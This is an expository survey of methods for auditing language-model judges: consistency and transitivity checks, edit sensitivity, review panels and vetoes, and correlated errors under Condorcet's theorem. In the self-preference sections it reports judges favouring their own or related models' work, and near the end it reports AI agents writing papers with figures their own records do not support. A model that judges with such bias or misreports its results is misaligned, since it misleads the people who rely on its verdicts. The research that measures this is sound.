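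Forecasts always vary a little, so a check needs to separate small discrepancies from serious ones. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a conflict between forecasts by the profit someone could make by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. A gambler could sell it a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that candidate wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins.

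Their measure assumes a market whose prices move as people trade. With p as the forecast for an event and q as the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For forecasts of 50% and 60%, V is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues set as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but V is about 0.057. The second conflict counts as more serious because an error of a few points matters more when a forecast is close to certainty.

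They applied this approach to ten rules, including negation, paraphrase and several rules for combined events. On questions from prediction websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 24% of the checks on whether two events would both happen.

Because the outcomes of these questions were known, Paleka and colleagues could also test whether consistent forecasters were more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The relationship between consistency and accuracy depended on the check. For a rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the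 website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that failed more negation checks tended to be slightly more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer several related questions, then moved its forecasts to the nearest values that were consistent with each other. This reduced violations of the rule they had targeted, but did not reliably reduce violations of other rules or make the forecasts more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had similarly found that when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question, large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

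A forecaster with no information about the events can pass negation and paraphrase checks perfectly by answering 50% to every question. Passing many different checks at once is harder, though a judge with a simple, consistent bias could still do it.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

If a judge prefers answer A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. This property is called transitivity. If the judge prefers C to A instead, its preferences form a cycle, and at least one of the three must be wrong if the answers have a true order of quality.

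Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles in the verdicts of four judges from 2024 and 2025. For each of 30 news articles, each judge compared every pair among eight summaries, which form 56 groups of three. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of these groups contained a cycle, compared with 25% for a judge that tossed a coin. But because each article has 56 groups, even these low rates meant that 33% to 50% of the articles had at least one cycle.

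Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing as few verdicts as possible. Overall, the repaired rankings were no closer to human rankings than those produced by simply counting wins. When one verdict in a cycle is wrong, the cycle alone doesn't show which one to reverse.

Cycles are more common when answers are close in quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from groups of three models. Its verdicts formed cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% in every group, close to the rate random choices would give. The researchers showed both judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so position bias could not have been the only cause.

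Such cycles affect published rankings. Some benchmarks save computation by comparing every model with a single baseline. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a benchmark with B as its baseline puts A above C, although the judge prefers C when it compares the two directly. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking of 20 models changed with the choice of baseline. Comparing every model with every other raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

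### SAGE: thirty verdicts on every question

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a test of judges that combines order swaps with transitivity. It uses 650 questions with six answers each. The judge sees each of the 15 possible pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in total. A full run costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model.

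The questions come with two sets of answers. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote one answer each. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so the differences between them are small.

SAGE's instability rate measures the effect of swapping the order:

instability = (pairs whose verdict does not reverse after the swap) / 15

The second measure is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. The two measures can give very different results for the same verdicts. Suppose a judge compares three answers and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever answer comes first in the prompt. Instability is zero because swapping the order never changes which answer wins, but no ranking fits all six verdicts. The ranking A, B, C fits four of them and conflicts with the two in which C beat A.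 Changing only one of those two would leave the judge contradicting itself on that pair, so the smallest number of changes is two.

This count is a lower bound on the judge's errors. If the answers have a true ranking, the number of errors is the number of verdicts that would have to change to match it. SAGE takes the smallest such number over all possible rankings, including the true one. In the example, the judge made two errors if the true ranking is A, B, C and four if it is C, B, A. The number of errors can be far higher than the bound. If a judge compares six answers and always prefers the longer one, its verdicts need no changes to match a ranking, even if the shorter answer is always better and all 30 verdicts are wrong.

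The argument holds only if there is a true ranking. One answer may be more accurate and another easier to follow, and the question may not settle which matters more. In that case, the bound shows only that the judge applied no single standard, not that it made mistakes.

Feng and colleagues tested 13 models. The table gives six of them, along with a group of human graders.

| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard |
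|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 1.33 | 4.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 0.115 | 0.396 | 1.76 | 6.36 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 4.43 | 7.69 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge, yet swapping the order of the answers changed its preference on a quarter of the hard pairs. If those answers have a true ranking, at least 4.08 of its 30 verdicts per question were wrong on average, or about 14%. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, so current judges may well do better.

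The two measures overlap more than their definitions suggest, because the two verdicts on an unstable pair contradict each other and at least one must be changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 15 × 0.250 = 3.75 unstable pairs per hard question, which account for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes. On the easy set, unstable pairs account for nearly all the changes. For this judge, the ranking measure added little to what a plain order swap already showed, and cycles among stable preferences were rare.

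Twenty graduate students judged a sample of 50 questions, and different people saw the two orders of each pair so that nobody could repeat a verdict from memory. The students' instability of 0.332 on the hard set therefore includes disagreement between people, whereas each model's figure compares that model only with itself. Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels are an unreliable gold standard. Their experiment shows that one person's preference between two similar answers is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that a person is less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro or that a majority of several people would be unreliable.

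### Fixed rubrics, panels and debate on SAGE

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for all 15 pairs. Instability fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed by 11.0%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to explain part of the inconsistency, but most of it remained. A fixed rubric could also make a judge consistently wrong, which would still improve both measures.

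Combining the verdicts of several models reduced instability slightly. A panel of three strong judges had an instability of 0.245 on the hard set, compared with 0.250 for its best member alone. With three weaker judges, instability on the easy set fell from 0.133 to 0.116.

Debate, in which several copies of one model discuss the answers before deciding, had mixed results. It raised the instability of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.129 to 0.334 on the easy set and from 0.386 to 0.651 on the hard set. For a 30-billion-parameter version, instability also rose on the easy set, from 0.180 to 0.261, but fell on the hard set, from 0.649 to 0.518.

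Feng and colleagues also found conflicts between the scores that judges gave to each answer separately and the judges' preferences in direct comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the answer it scored higher in 68.5% of pairs on the easy set and 32.5% on the hard set. Tied scores may explain much of the lower figure, since similar answers often receive the same score even when the judge prefers one of them side by side.

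### What consistency says about a single verdict

Feng and colleagues also compared SAGE with two benchmarks that have known correct verdicts. Judges that were less consistent on SAGE made more errors on both. The correlations were about 0.8 for LLMBar, which pairs a correct answer with an attractive wrong one, and between 0.88 and 0.89 for RewardBench 2.

These correlations compare 13 models with one another. Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so SAGE can help an auditor choose between judges. But the correlations don't show that a judge's consistent verdicts are correct, or even much more accurate than its inconsistent ones. An auditor has to compare individual verdicts from the same judge or panel to find that out.

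Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, calculated a risk score for each majority verdict of a panel of judges, without using correct labels. The score combined how undecided the panel was, how far each judge departed from what the others' verdicts predicted, and how sensitive the judges were to swapped answers and altered rubrics. On LLMBar, a wrong verdict had a higher risk score than a right one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

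The score was still useful for deciding what to check first. Across all the LLMBar items, 37.1% of the panel's verdicts were wrong, compared with 23.8% in the half with the lowest risk. But an auditor who accepted that half without review would have missed those remaining errors.

### Edits that should change the verdict

Order swaps and paraphrases test only whether a verdict stays the same when it should. To test also whether it changes when it should, Chen and colleagues define a rate for each kind of edit:

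S = share of verdicts that stay the same after an irrelevant edit

R = share of verdicts that change after a relevant edit

A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but each would score 0.5 if the two rates were averaged, so an auditor needs to report S and R separately.

Chen and colleagues also prove that neither rate limits the other. For any values of S and R between 0 and 1, they construct a judge that keeps its verdict with probability S after an irrelevant edit and changes it with probability R after a relevant one. The two probabilities can be set independently because the two groups of edits do not overlap. This judge is artificial, and the two rates might well be related in real models. But the proof rules out inferring R from S, however high S is.

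To measure both rates, they asked seven judges whether scientific sentences claimed more than their evidence supported. Suppose a trial found that a drug may shorten recovery in adults over 60. Changing "adults over 60" to "adults" makes the claim broader, and changing "may shorten" to "shortens" makes it more certain. Both edits should affect the verdict, but making the wording more formal should not.

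A language model wrote the edits, and three people independently decided whether each edit made the sentence claim more. The researchers asked each judge for a graded score and applied their own cut-off, chosen to keep S at 0.90 or above. The table gives the average share of verdicts that changed.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the claim to another field | Yes | 44.5% |
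| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Yes | 37.9% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Use more formal wording | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges kept nearly all the verdicts they should have kept, but also kept about two-thirds of those they should have changed. Llama 4 Scout had an S of 0.979 and an R of only 0.093. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly less stable, with an S of 0.917, but had the highest R, at 0.561. At these cut-offs, an audit that measured only stability would have rated Llama 4 Scout above Claude Haiku 4.5.

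The results apply only to judging whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, and a judge might respond much better to a wrong number in a calculation. A coarse grading scale could also hide some of a judge's sensitivity, because a small change can affect its assessment without changing the grade.

Chen and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that measured this second property in judges. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a testing tool published a few months before their paper, already included edits that should reverse a verdict, as well as paraphrases and formatting changes that should not.

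Suitable edits are hard to write. Chen and colleagues meant some of their edits to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, but the model added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. The human readers judged that about two-thirds of a first batch of 46 changed the claim. After software filtered out such phrases, the readers still could not agree on whether a more precise description of the same thing changed the claim, and the researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening edit from the results.

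Relevant edits require some outside knowledge, because someone has to establish that the correct verdict has changed. This can take less work than grading an answer from scratch. For example, a reader can tell that "shortens" is a stronger claim than "may shorten" without knowing much about the drug. If the judge gives both versions the same verdict when the correct verdicts differ, at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

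## Having models review other models' verdicts

Auditors who question one judge repeatedly, even in different words, can miss an error that the judge makes every time. A different model may not make that error, so auditors also ask other models to check an answer or a verdict. Peer review protocols differ mainly in what each reviewer reads and in how software combines their opinions into one result.

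### One reviewer

In the simplest protocol, a second model reviews an item that a first model has already judged. The auditor can show the second model only the question and the answer, then compare the two verdicts. Alternatively, the auditor can include the first model's verdict and reasoning and ask whether they are right. This gives the second model specific claims to check, but its opinion is no longer independent.

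In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used a reviewer model to judge whether models that solved hard science problems had derived the answers or had taken shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and testing it on a few cases. The reviewer received the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer or whether the final answer had been marked correct, so it could not simply treat every wrong answer as a shortcut. It returned an analysis of the essential steps, a yes-or-no verdict and quotations as evidence.

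Experts with PhDs labelled 300 of these solutions. A single reviewer agreed with the experts 71.6% of the time. The reviewer was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, except for Gemini's own solutions, which Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed.

When one reviewer disagrees with one judge, a third opinion can break the tie.

### A panel that votes separately

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, built a panel from three small models by different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model judged every answer without seeing the others' verdicts. For factual questions, each judge compared the answer with a reference and marked it "correct" or "incorrect", and the majority decided. For chatbot comparisons, each judge gave a score from 1 to 5 and the panel's verdict was the average, because three judges often produced no clear majority.

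The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and human labels on three sets of factual questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did on all three sets, and it cost between a seventh and an eighth as much. However, much of GPT-4's shortfall on Natural Questions came from the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to "overthink" and to ignore wider questions of fact, its kappa rose to 0.725.

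The panel was only slightly better than its best member, as in the SAGE tests. Its practical advantage is that the auditor does not need to know in advance which member is best, which can change between datasets. Command R, for example, was the best single judge on TriviaQA but the worst on HotpotQA.

The same protocol works with larger models. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 scores for diagnoses by ten models, more than its medical experts could provide. Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored every output separately, without knowing which model had written it, and the final score was the mean of their three scores.

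### Giving better reviewers more weight

A plain vote counts a weak reviewer as much as a strong one. Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, proposed a method called peer rank, in which the models being ranked also act as the reviewers, and a model's rank determines how much its reviews count. It works as follows:

1. Every model answers every question.
2. Every model reviews each pair of answers in both orders and picks a winner or declares a tie.
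3. For each reviewer r and contestant c, software calculates the win rate W(r, c), which is the share of c's comparisons that c won according to r. A tie counts as half a win.
4. All reviewers start with the same weight α. Each contestant's score is the weighted average of its win rates.
5. Software converts the scores into new weights, so that the lowest-scoring model gets 0 and all the weights add up to 1.
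6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the weights stop changing.

In symbols, steps 4 and 5 are

score(c) = Σ_r α(r) × W(r, c)

m(r) = (score(r) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

new α(r) = m(r) / Σ m

Suppose three models review one another and report these win rates:

| Reviewer | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
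| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, the scores are 0.63 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.37 for C. Step 5 turns them into weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. After a few more rounds, the scores settle at 0.76, 0.54 and 0.20, and the weights at 0.625, 0.375 and 0, so C's reviews no longer count.

That is the right outcome if C writes poor answers and favours them. But the table could look the same if the other two models wrote long, mistaken answers and preferred them, while C was right. C would lose its influence in that case too, because the calculation assumes that models that write better answers also judge better, and it uses the reviewers' own votes to decide which answers are better.

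Li and colleagues tested the method on 80 open-ended questions with models from 2023. GPT-4 received 48.8% of the weight and Claude received 37.7%. The weighted reviews matched the majority preference of human raters on 67.3% of comparisons, and GPT-4's reviews alone matched it on 64.3%. GPT-4 won 85.6% of its comparisons according to its own reviews and 82.2% according to human raters. Its win rate was 74.9% with equal weights, which was further from the human figure than GPT-4's own estimate, and 80.2% with the final weights.

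The cost grows quickly. Five models need 100 reviews for every question (10 pairs, two orders and five reviewers), and ten models need 900.

Ning, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PiCO*, reduced the number of reviews by sending each pair of unlabelled answers to five randomly chosen reviewers, which could include a model that wrote one of them. Each reviewer that prefers an answer adds its weight to that answer's score. PiCO then searches for the weights that correlate most strongly with the models' total scores, removes the lowest-scoring reviewer and repeats the search until 40% of the reviewers remain. In their tests on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, PRD's weighting produced a ranking closer to the human one than a simple majority vote did. PiCO rests on the same assumption as PRD, and neither method checks it against an outside standard.

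### Discussion and debate

In the protocols above, reviewers never read one another's opinions. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, had them talk before voting. Several copies of one model received the same question and the same two answers, but each copy had its own role description, such as a critic or a member of the public. They tried three ways of passing messages:

- In one-by-one discussion, the reviewers speak in a fixed order and each reads everything said so far.
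- In simultaneous discussion, all reviewers write at once and read the others' messages in the next round.
- In summarised discussion, they also write at once, but another model condenses each round into a summary for everyone.

The reviewers did not have to reach a consensus. After two rounds, software took the majority preference or, for tasks that required scores, the average score.

On 80 open-ended questions, discussion raised the share of verdicts that matched the human majority from 53.8% to 60.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4. Those gains are only five and two questions, so the GPT-4 result in particular could easily be chance. When the copies of GPT-3.5 all had the same role, agreement stayed at 53.8%. The simultaneous and summarised versions of the discussion both reached 55%, and extra rounds didn't clearly improve agreement.

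Li and colleagues also tested discussion, but between different models. Two reviewers wrote separate reviews, then read each other's and exchanged up to four messages. On 140 questions that called for long answers, GPT-4 alone agreed with human experts 72.9% of the time and Claude alone 67.1%. After discussion, agreement was 74.3% if GPT-4 spoke first and 72.9% if Claude did. The weaker reviewer gained most, but this helps only if the auditor could not have used the stronger one from the start.

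In later tests on SAGE, debate made small judges less stable more often than it helped them.

### Leniency and the minority veto

A majority vote cannot catch an error that most reviewers miss. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

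Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (the true positive rate), but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (the true negative rate). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate, 53.5%, but also the lowest true positive rate, 83.8%. Some models that users rated highly as chatbots were poor at catching errors, which weakens the assumption behind PRD and PiCO that strong contestants make strong reviewers.

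Majority voting had a true negative rate of only 19.2% because it needs many judges to reject the same feedback. If 14 judges each had a 25% chance of rejecting a piece of invalid feedback, and their errors were independent, at least seven would reject it only about 4% of the time, while at least four would reject it about 48% of the time.

Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This raised the true negative rate to 30.9% and kept the true positive rate at 95.5%. The improvement is well short of 48%, partly because the judges tended to miss the same errors.

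The veto looks better if the auditor wants only the overall share of valid feedback. The largest error in that share for a single model's feedback was 17.6 percentage points with the worst individual judge, 4.8 with a majority vote and 2.8 with the veto. Before the researchers repaired missing or wrongly formatted verdicts, the majority vote's error was 14.8 points. The veto hardly needed the repairs, because a missing verdict does not count as a vote to reject.

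A small error in the total can hide many wrong verdicts. Suppose 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback are invalid. At the veto's rates, the panel would reject about 23 of the 75 and wrongly reject about 42 of the 925 valid ones. It would pass about 935 pieces, close to the 925 that are valid, but about 52 of those passed would be invalid and most of its rejections would be mistakes. A developer could use the total to compare models, but should not use the individual verdicts to decide which feedback students see.

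Jain and colleagues used their human labels to set the veto threshold at four votes, so the error may be higher than 2.8 points on new feedback. They reduced the error further with a statistical correction that also requires labels. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) avoids choosing a threshold by accepting database code only when every judge agrees, so any one judge can veto it. That suits software where a bad acceptance does much more harm than a needless rejection.

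Newer reviewers still miss errors. Ren and colleagues' final panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. In one case, the reviewing model accepted a claim in one solution that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1,867.

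The three-model medical jury, however, was consistently stricter than the human experts, and adding a veto would have made it stricter still. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a panel is too lenient or too strict before changing its voting rule.

### Self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) distinguished self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text over text by other models or people, from self-recognition, its ability to tell which text is its own. A model can prefer its own text without recognising it, for instance because it rates the style it writes in highly. Removing authors' names from the prompt therefore may not remove the preference.

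Ren and colleagues looked for self-preference among their reviewers. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions as shortcuts and 41.9% of other models' solutions. This gap may reflect favouritism, but fair reviews could also produce it if GPT-5.2's own solutions contained fewer shortcuts.

Outside reviewers can help to separate the two explanations. The other two models flagged only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, so GPT-5.2 was 13.7 points stricter on its own work than they were. The next step is to make the same comparison on everyone else's work:

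favouritism = (GPT-5.2's rate − outsiders' rate, on others' work) − (GPT-5.2's rate − outsiders' rate, on its own work)

If the outsiders had flagged 20% of the other models' solutions, GPT-5.2 would have been 21.9 points stricter than they were on those solutions but only 13.7 points stricter on its own, which would suggest a bias of about 8 points towards its own work. If they had flagged 35%, GPT-5.2 would have been only 6.9 points stricter on the other models' solutions, and therefore stricter on its own work than on theirs, relative to the outsiders.

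Several studies from 2026 try to make such comparisons fair, and they reach different results. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared where each judge ranked its own medical answer with where the rest of the panel ranked it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, by between 0.32 and 2.94 positions. The results depended heavily on the measure used. A judge called Terra gave its own answers lower raw scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. Both results can occur when a judge gives low scores to all answers.

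*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after allowing for the quality of the work and differences between judges. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between the scores it gave its own work and those it gave others' work, but nearly every other judge also rated its work highly.

Agreement with the rest of the panel is also an imperfect test, because a judge may give the correct treatment for a disease and score that answer highly while weaker judges mark it down. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) deals with this problem by looking only at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong. It measures how often the judge votes for its own wrong answer, then subtracts how often the judge votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Any excess cannot be due to the judge's answer being better,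 but the method needs questions with known answers.

### Removing a model from its own review

Barring a model from reviewing its own work avoids the problem, so researchers don't have to measure it. Ren and colleagues did this in their final panel and calculated how much it reduced agreement with the experts. The panel agreed with the experts 77.7% of the time when all three reviewers voted on every solution, and 75.4% when the model that wrote the solution did not vote. Replacing that model with a weaker reviewer, DeepSeek-V3.2, lowered agreement to 72.7%.

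The 2.3-point loss is about seven of the 300 solutions, so it is not a precise estimate. Li and colleagues also found that ignoring a model's reviews of itself made their rankings worse, so losing a capable reviewer can do more harm than its bias did.

The rule can also introduce bias. Ren and colleagues' panel flagged a solution if at least two reviewers found a shortcut in it. Three reviewers checked work by models outside the panel, but only two checked a panel member's work, so both had to find the shortcut. If each reviewer had an independent 60% chance of noticing a real shortcut, the panel would catch 65% of outsiders' shortcuts and 36% of its own members'. Ren and colleagues therefore used a single judge from another company when they compared successive versions of a model.

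A reviewing model may also favour models closely related to it. In Verga and colleagues' chatbot comparisons, GPT-4 as a judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second, although human votes put it fourth. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats the judge's developer as a separate factor to test, and cites other work in which judges favoured models that were from the same family or behaved similarly. An auditor who compares products from several companies should therefore check whether removing each company's judges from the panel changes the ranking.

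### How other opinions change a review

Reviewers that discuss a verdict can mislead as well as correct one another. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict most often, but the order of speaking also affected which model gave way. When GPT-4 and Claude initially disagreed, neither changed its verdict if it had spoken first. Agreement may therefore reflect which model spoke first rather than which had the better argument.

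Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested the influence of other opinions more directly. A model answered a question, read replies from six named, fictional people and answered again. The researchers controlled whether the replies were all right, all wrong or evenly split. Judges then rated the revised answer from 1 to 5 twice, once without seeing the six replies and once with them.

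The replies affected the model's answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers used a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer endorsed a particular false claim. That probability averaged 14.2% when the model answered again without seeing any replies, 9.0% when it saw six correct replies, and 32.6% when it saw six wrong ones.

The replies also changed the ratings of answers whose wording stayed the same, but the direction of the change depended on the judge. Mistral 7B tended to give higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5's ratings showed almost no change. Averaging the judges' ratings could hide the effect because the shifts would partly cancel out.

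This is only indirect evidence about peer review. The six people answered the question rather than judging the answer, and the analysis did not separate answers that agreed with them from answers that did not. The result shows that extra opinions in the prompt can change a rating, but not that judges copy the majority.

Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge should rate the answer before seeing the other opinions, then read them and report whether its rating changes. The auditor keeps the independent rating and can measure how much the discussion influenced the judge. A reference answer also helped the four open-weight judges, which gave known correct answers a 4 or a 5 in 97.5% of cases with a reference and 73.3% without one.

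### Thirty AI-written papers and a second judge

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) applied a second judge to a task much harder than rating a short answer. In the benchmark, nine AI agents had each tried to write follow-up papers to 15 scientific publications. GPT-6 Astra used a detailed rubric to check every paper for integrity problems, such as reporting 400 rounds of training when the agent's own records showed 320. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed.

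The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 re-grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions, rubric and grading code. Claude passed 12 of them, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. The two judges reached the same overall verdict on 22 papers. Claude passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

Running either judge again would not have revealed this difference. On papers graded more than once, GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict on 93% to 99% of the individual criteria, and Claude on 98% to 100%. The two judges agreed with each other on 81.2% of verdicts on the integrity criteria, with a kappa of 0.38.

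| Developer of the agent | Papers | Criteria failed by GPT-6 Astra | Criteria failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order. In percentage points, Claude was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, which is what self-preference would produce. But the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and relative to the official failure rate, Claude was more lenient towards OpenAI's agents than Anthropic's. The pattern could also arise if GPT-6 Astra were too harsh on Anthropic's agents.

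The two judges also ran in different software with different access to the files, so the model may not be the only cause of the disagreement. The re-grading shows that the pass rate depends on the judging set-up, but nobody checked which judge was right on the criteria where they differed, so we can't tell whether 6 or 12 is closer to the truth.

A second check that works differently can add more than another model reading the same text. In another part of the study, which did have human labels, Claude Opus 5.5 checked whether numbers in the papers came from the experiments they were supposed to describe. It accepted 95% of the numbers that people had traced to the right experiment, but also 36% of those they had not. A simple program that compared each number and its surrounding words with the agents' result files accepted only 13% of the unsupported numbers, although it also failed to confirm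 about half of the supported ones. On a subset held out for testing, people had traced 51 of the 52 numbers that both Claude and the program accepted.

### Separate votes before discussion

Reviews are most independent when each model votes separately. No model can then defer to one that answered earlier, and every disagreement stays on record. The models may still share mistakes because of similar training.

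Discussion gives reviewers the most information, because a reviewer that overlooked a missing condition or a wrong factor can read another's objection and check it. This helps most when the objection includes specifics that can be verified, such as the factorisation 23² × 1,867. If a reviewer objects only that one answer "feels more complete", the others learn little beyond that reviewer's opinion.

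An auditor can collect and save separate verdicts first, then open a discussion only on the items where reviewers disagree. This saves computation, but it misses items on which every reviewer made the same mistake, so a person should check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. When a reviewer changes its verdict during discussion, the auditor should check whether a fact or calculation prompted the change. If the only new information was that two other models disagreed, the original verdict is the better one to count.

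## How much evidence several agreeing models provide

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that decide by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two premises. The first is that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. The second is that the voters are independent, so learning that one of them is right tells you nothing about whether the others are. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right as the jury grows, and the probability approaches 100%.

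The theorem explains the appeal of panels. Suppose three independent judges are each right 80% of the time:

all three right = 0.8³ = 0.512

exactly two right = 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384

majority right = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges choose between two answers, each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items and wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. They therefore agree on 52% of items, and a unanimous verdict is wrong about 0.8 / 52 = 1.5% of the time.

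Now suppose that on half the items, all three judges repeat one shared vote, which is right 80% of the time, and on the other half they vote independently as before. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the unanimous verdicts change:

unanimous and right = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.656

unanimous and wrong = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104

wrong, if unanimous = 0.104 / (0.656 + 0.104) = 13.7%

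A unanimous verdict is now about nine times as likely to be wrong. The judges also agree on 76% of items, up from 52%, so an auditor who took agreement as a sign of quality would think the panel had improved. The majority is right 84.8% of the time.

Adding judges makes unanimity less trustworthy in this example. With nine judges, 17.6% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. Nine independent votes rarely all agree, so most unanimous verdicts come from the items where the judges share a vote. The majority verdict improves with more judges, but its accuracy cannot exceed 90%, because the shared vote is wrong on a tenth of all items.

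### Why separate votes are not independent

Keeping the judges from reading one another's verdicts prevents copying, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes this to causes that affect several votes at once, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking. If three models read the same persuasive but faulty proof, it can mislead all three.

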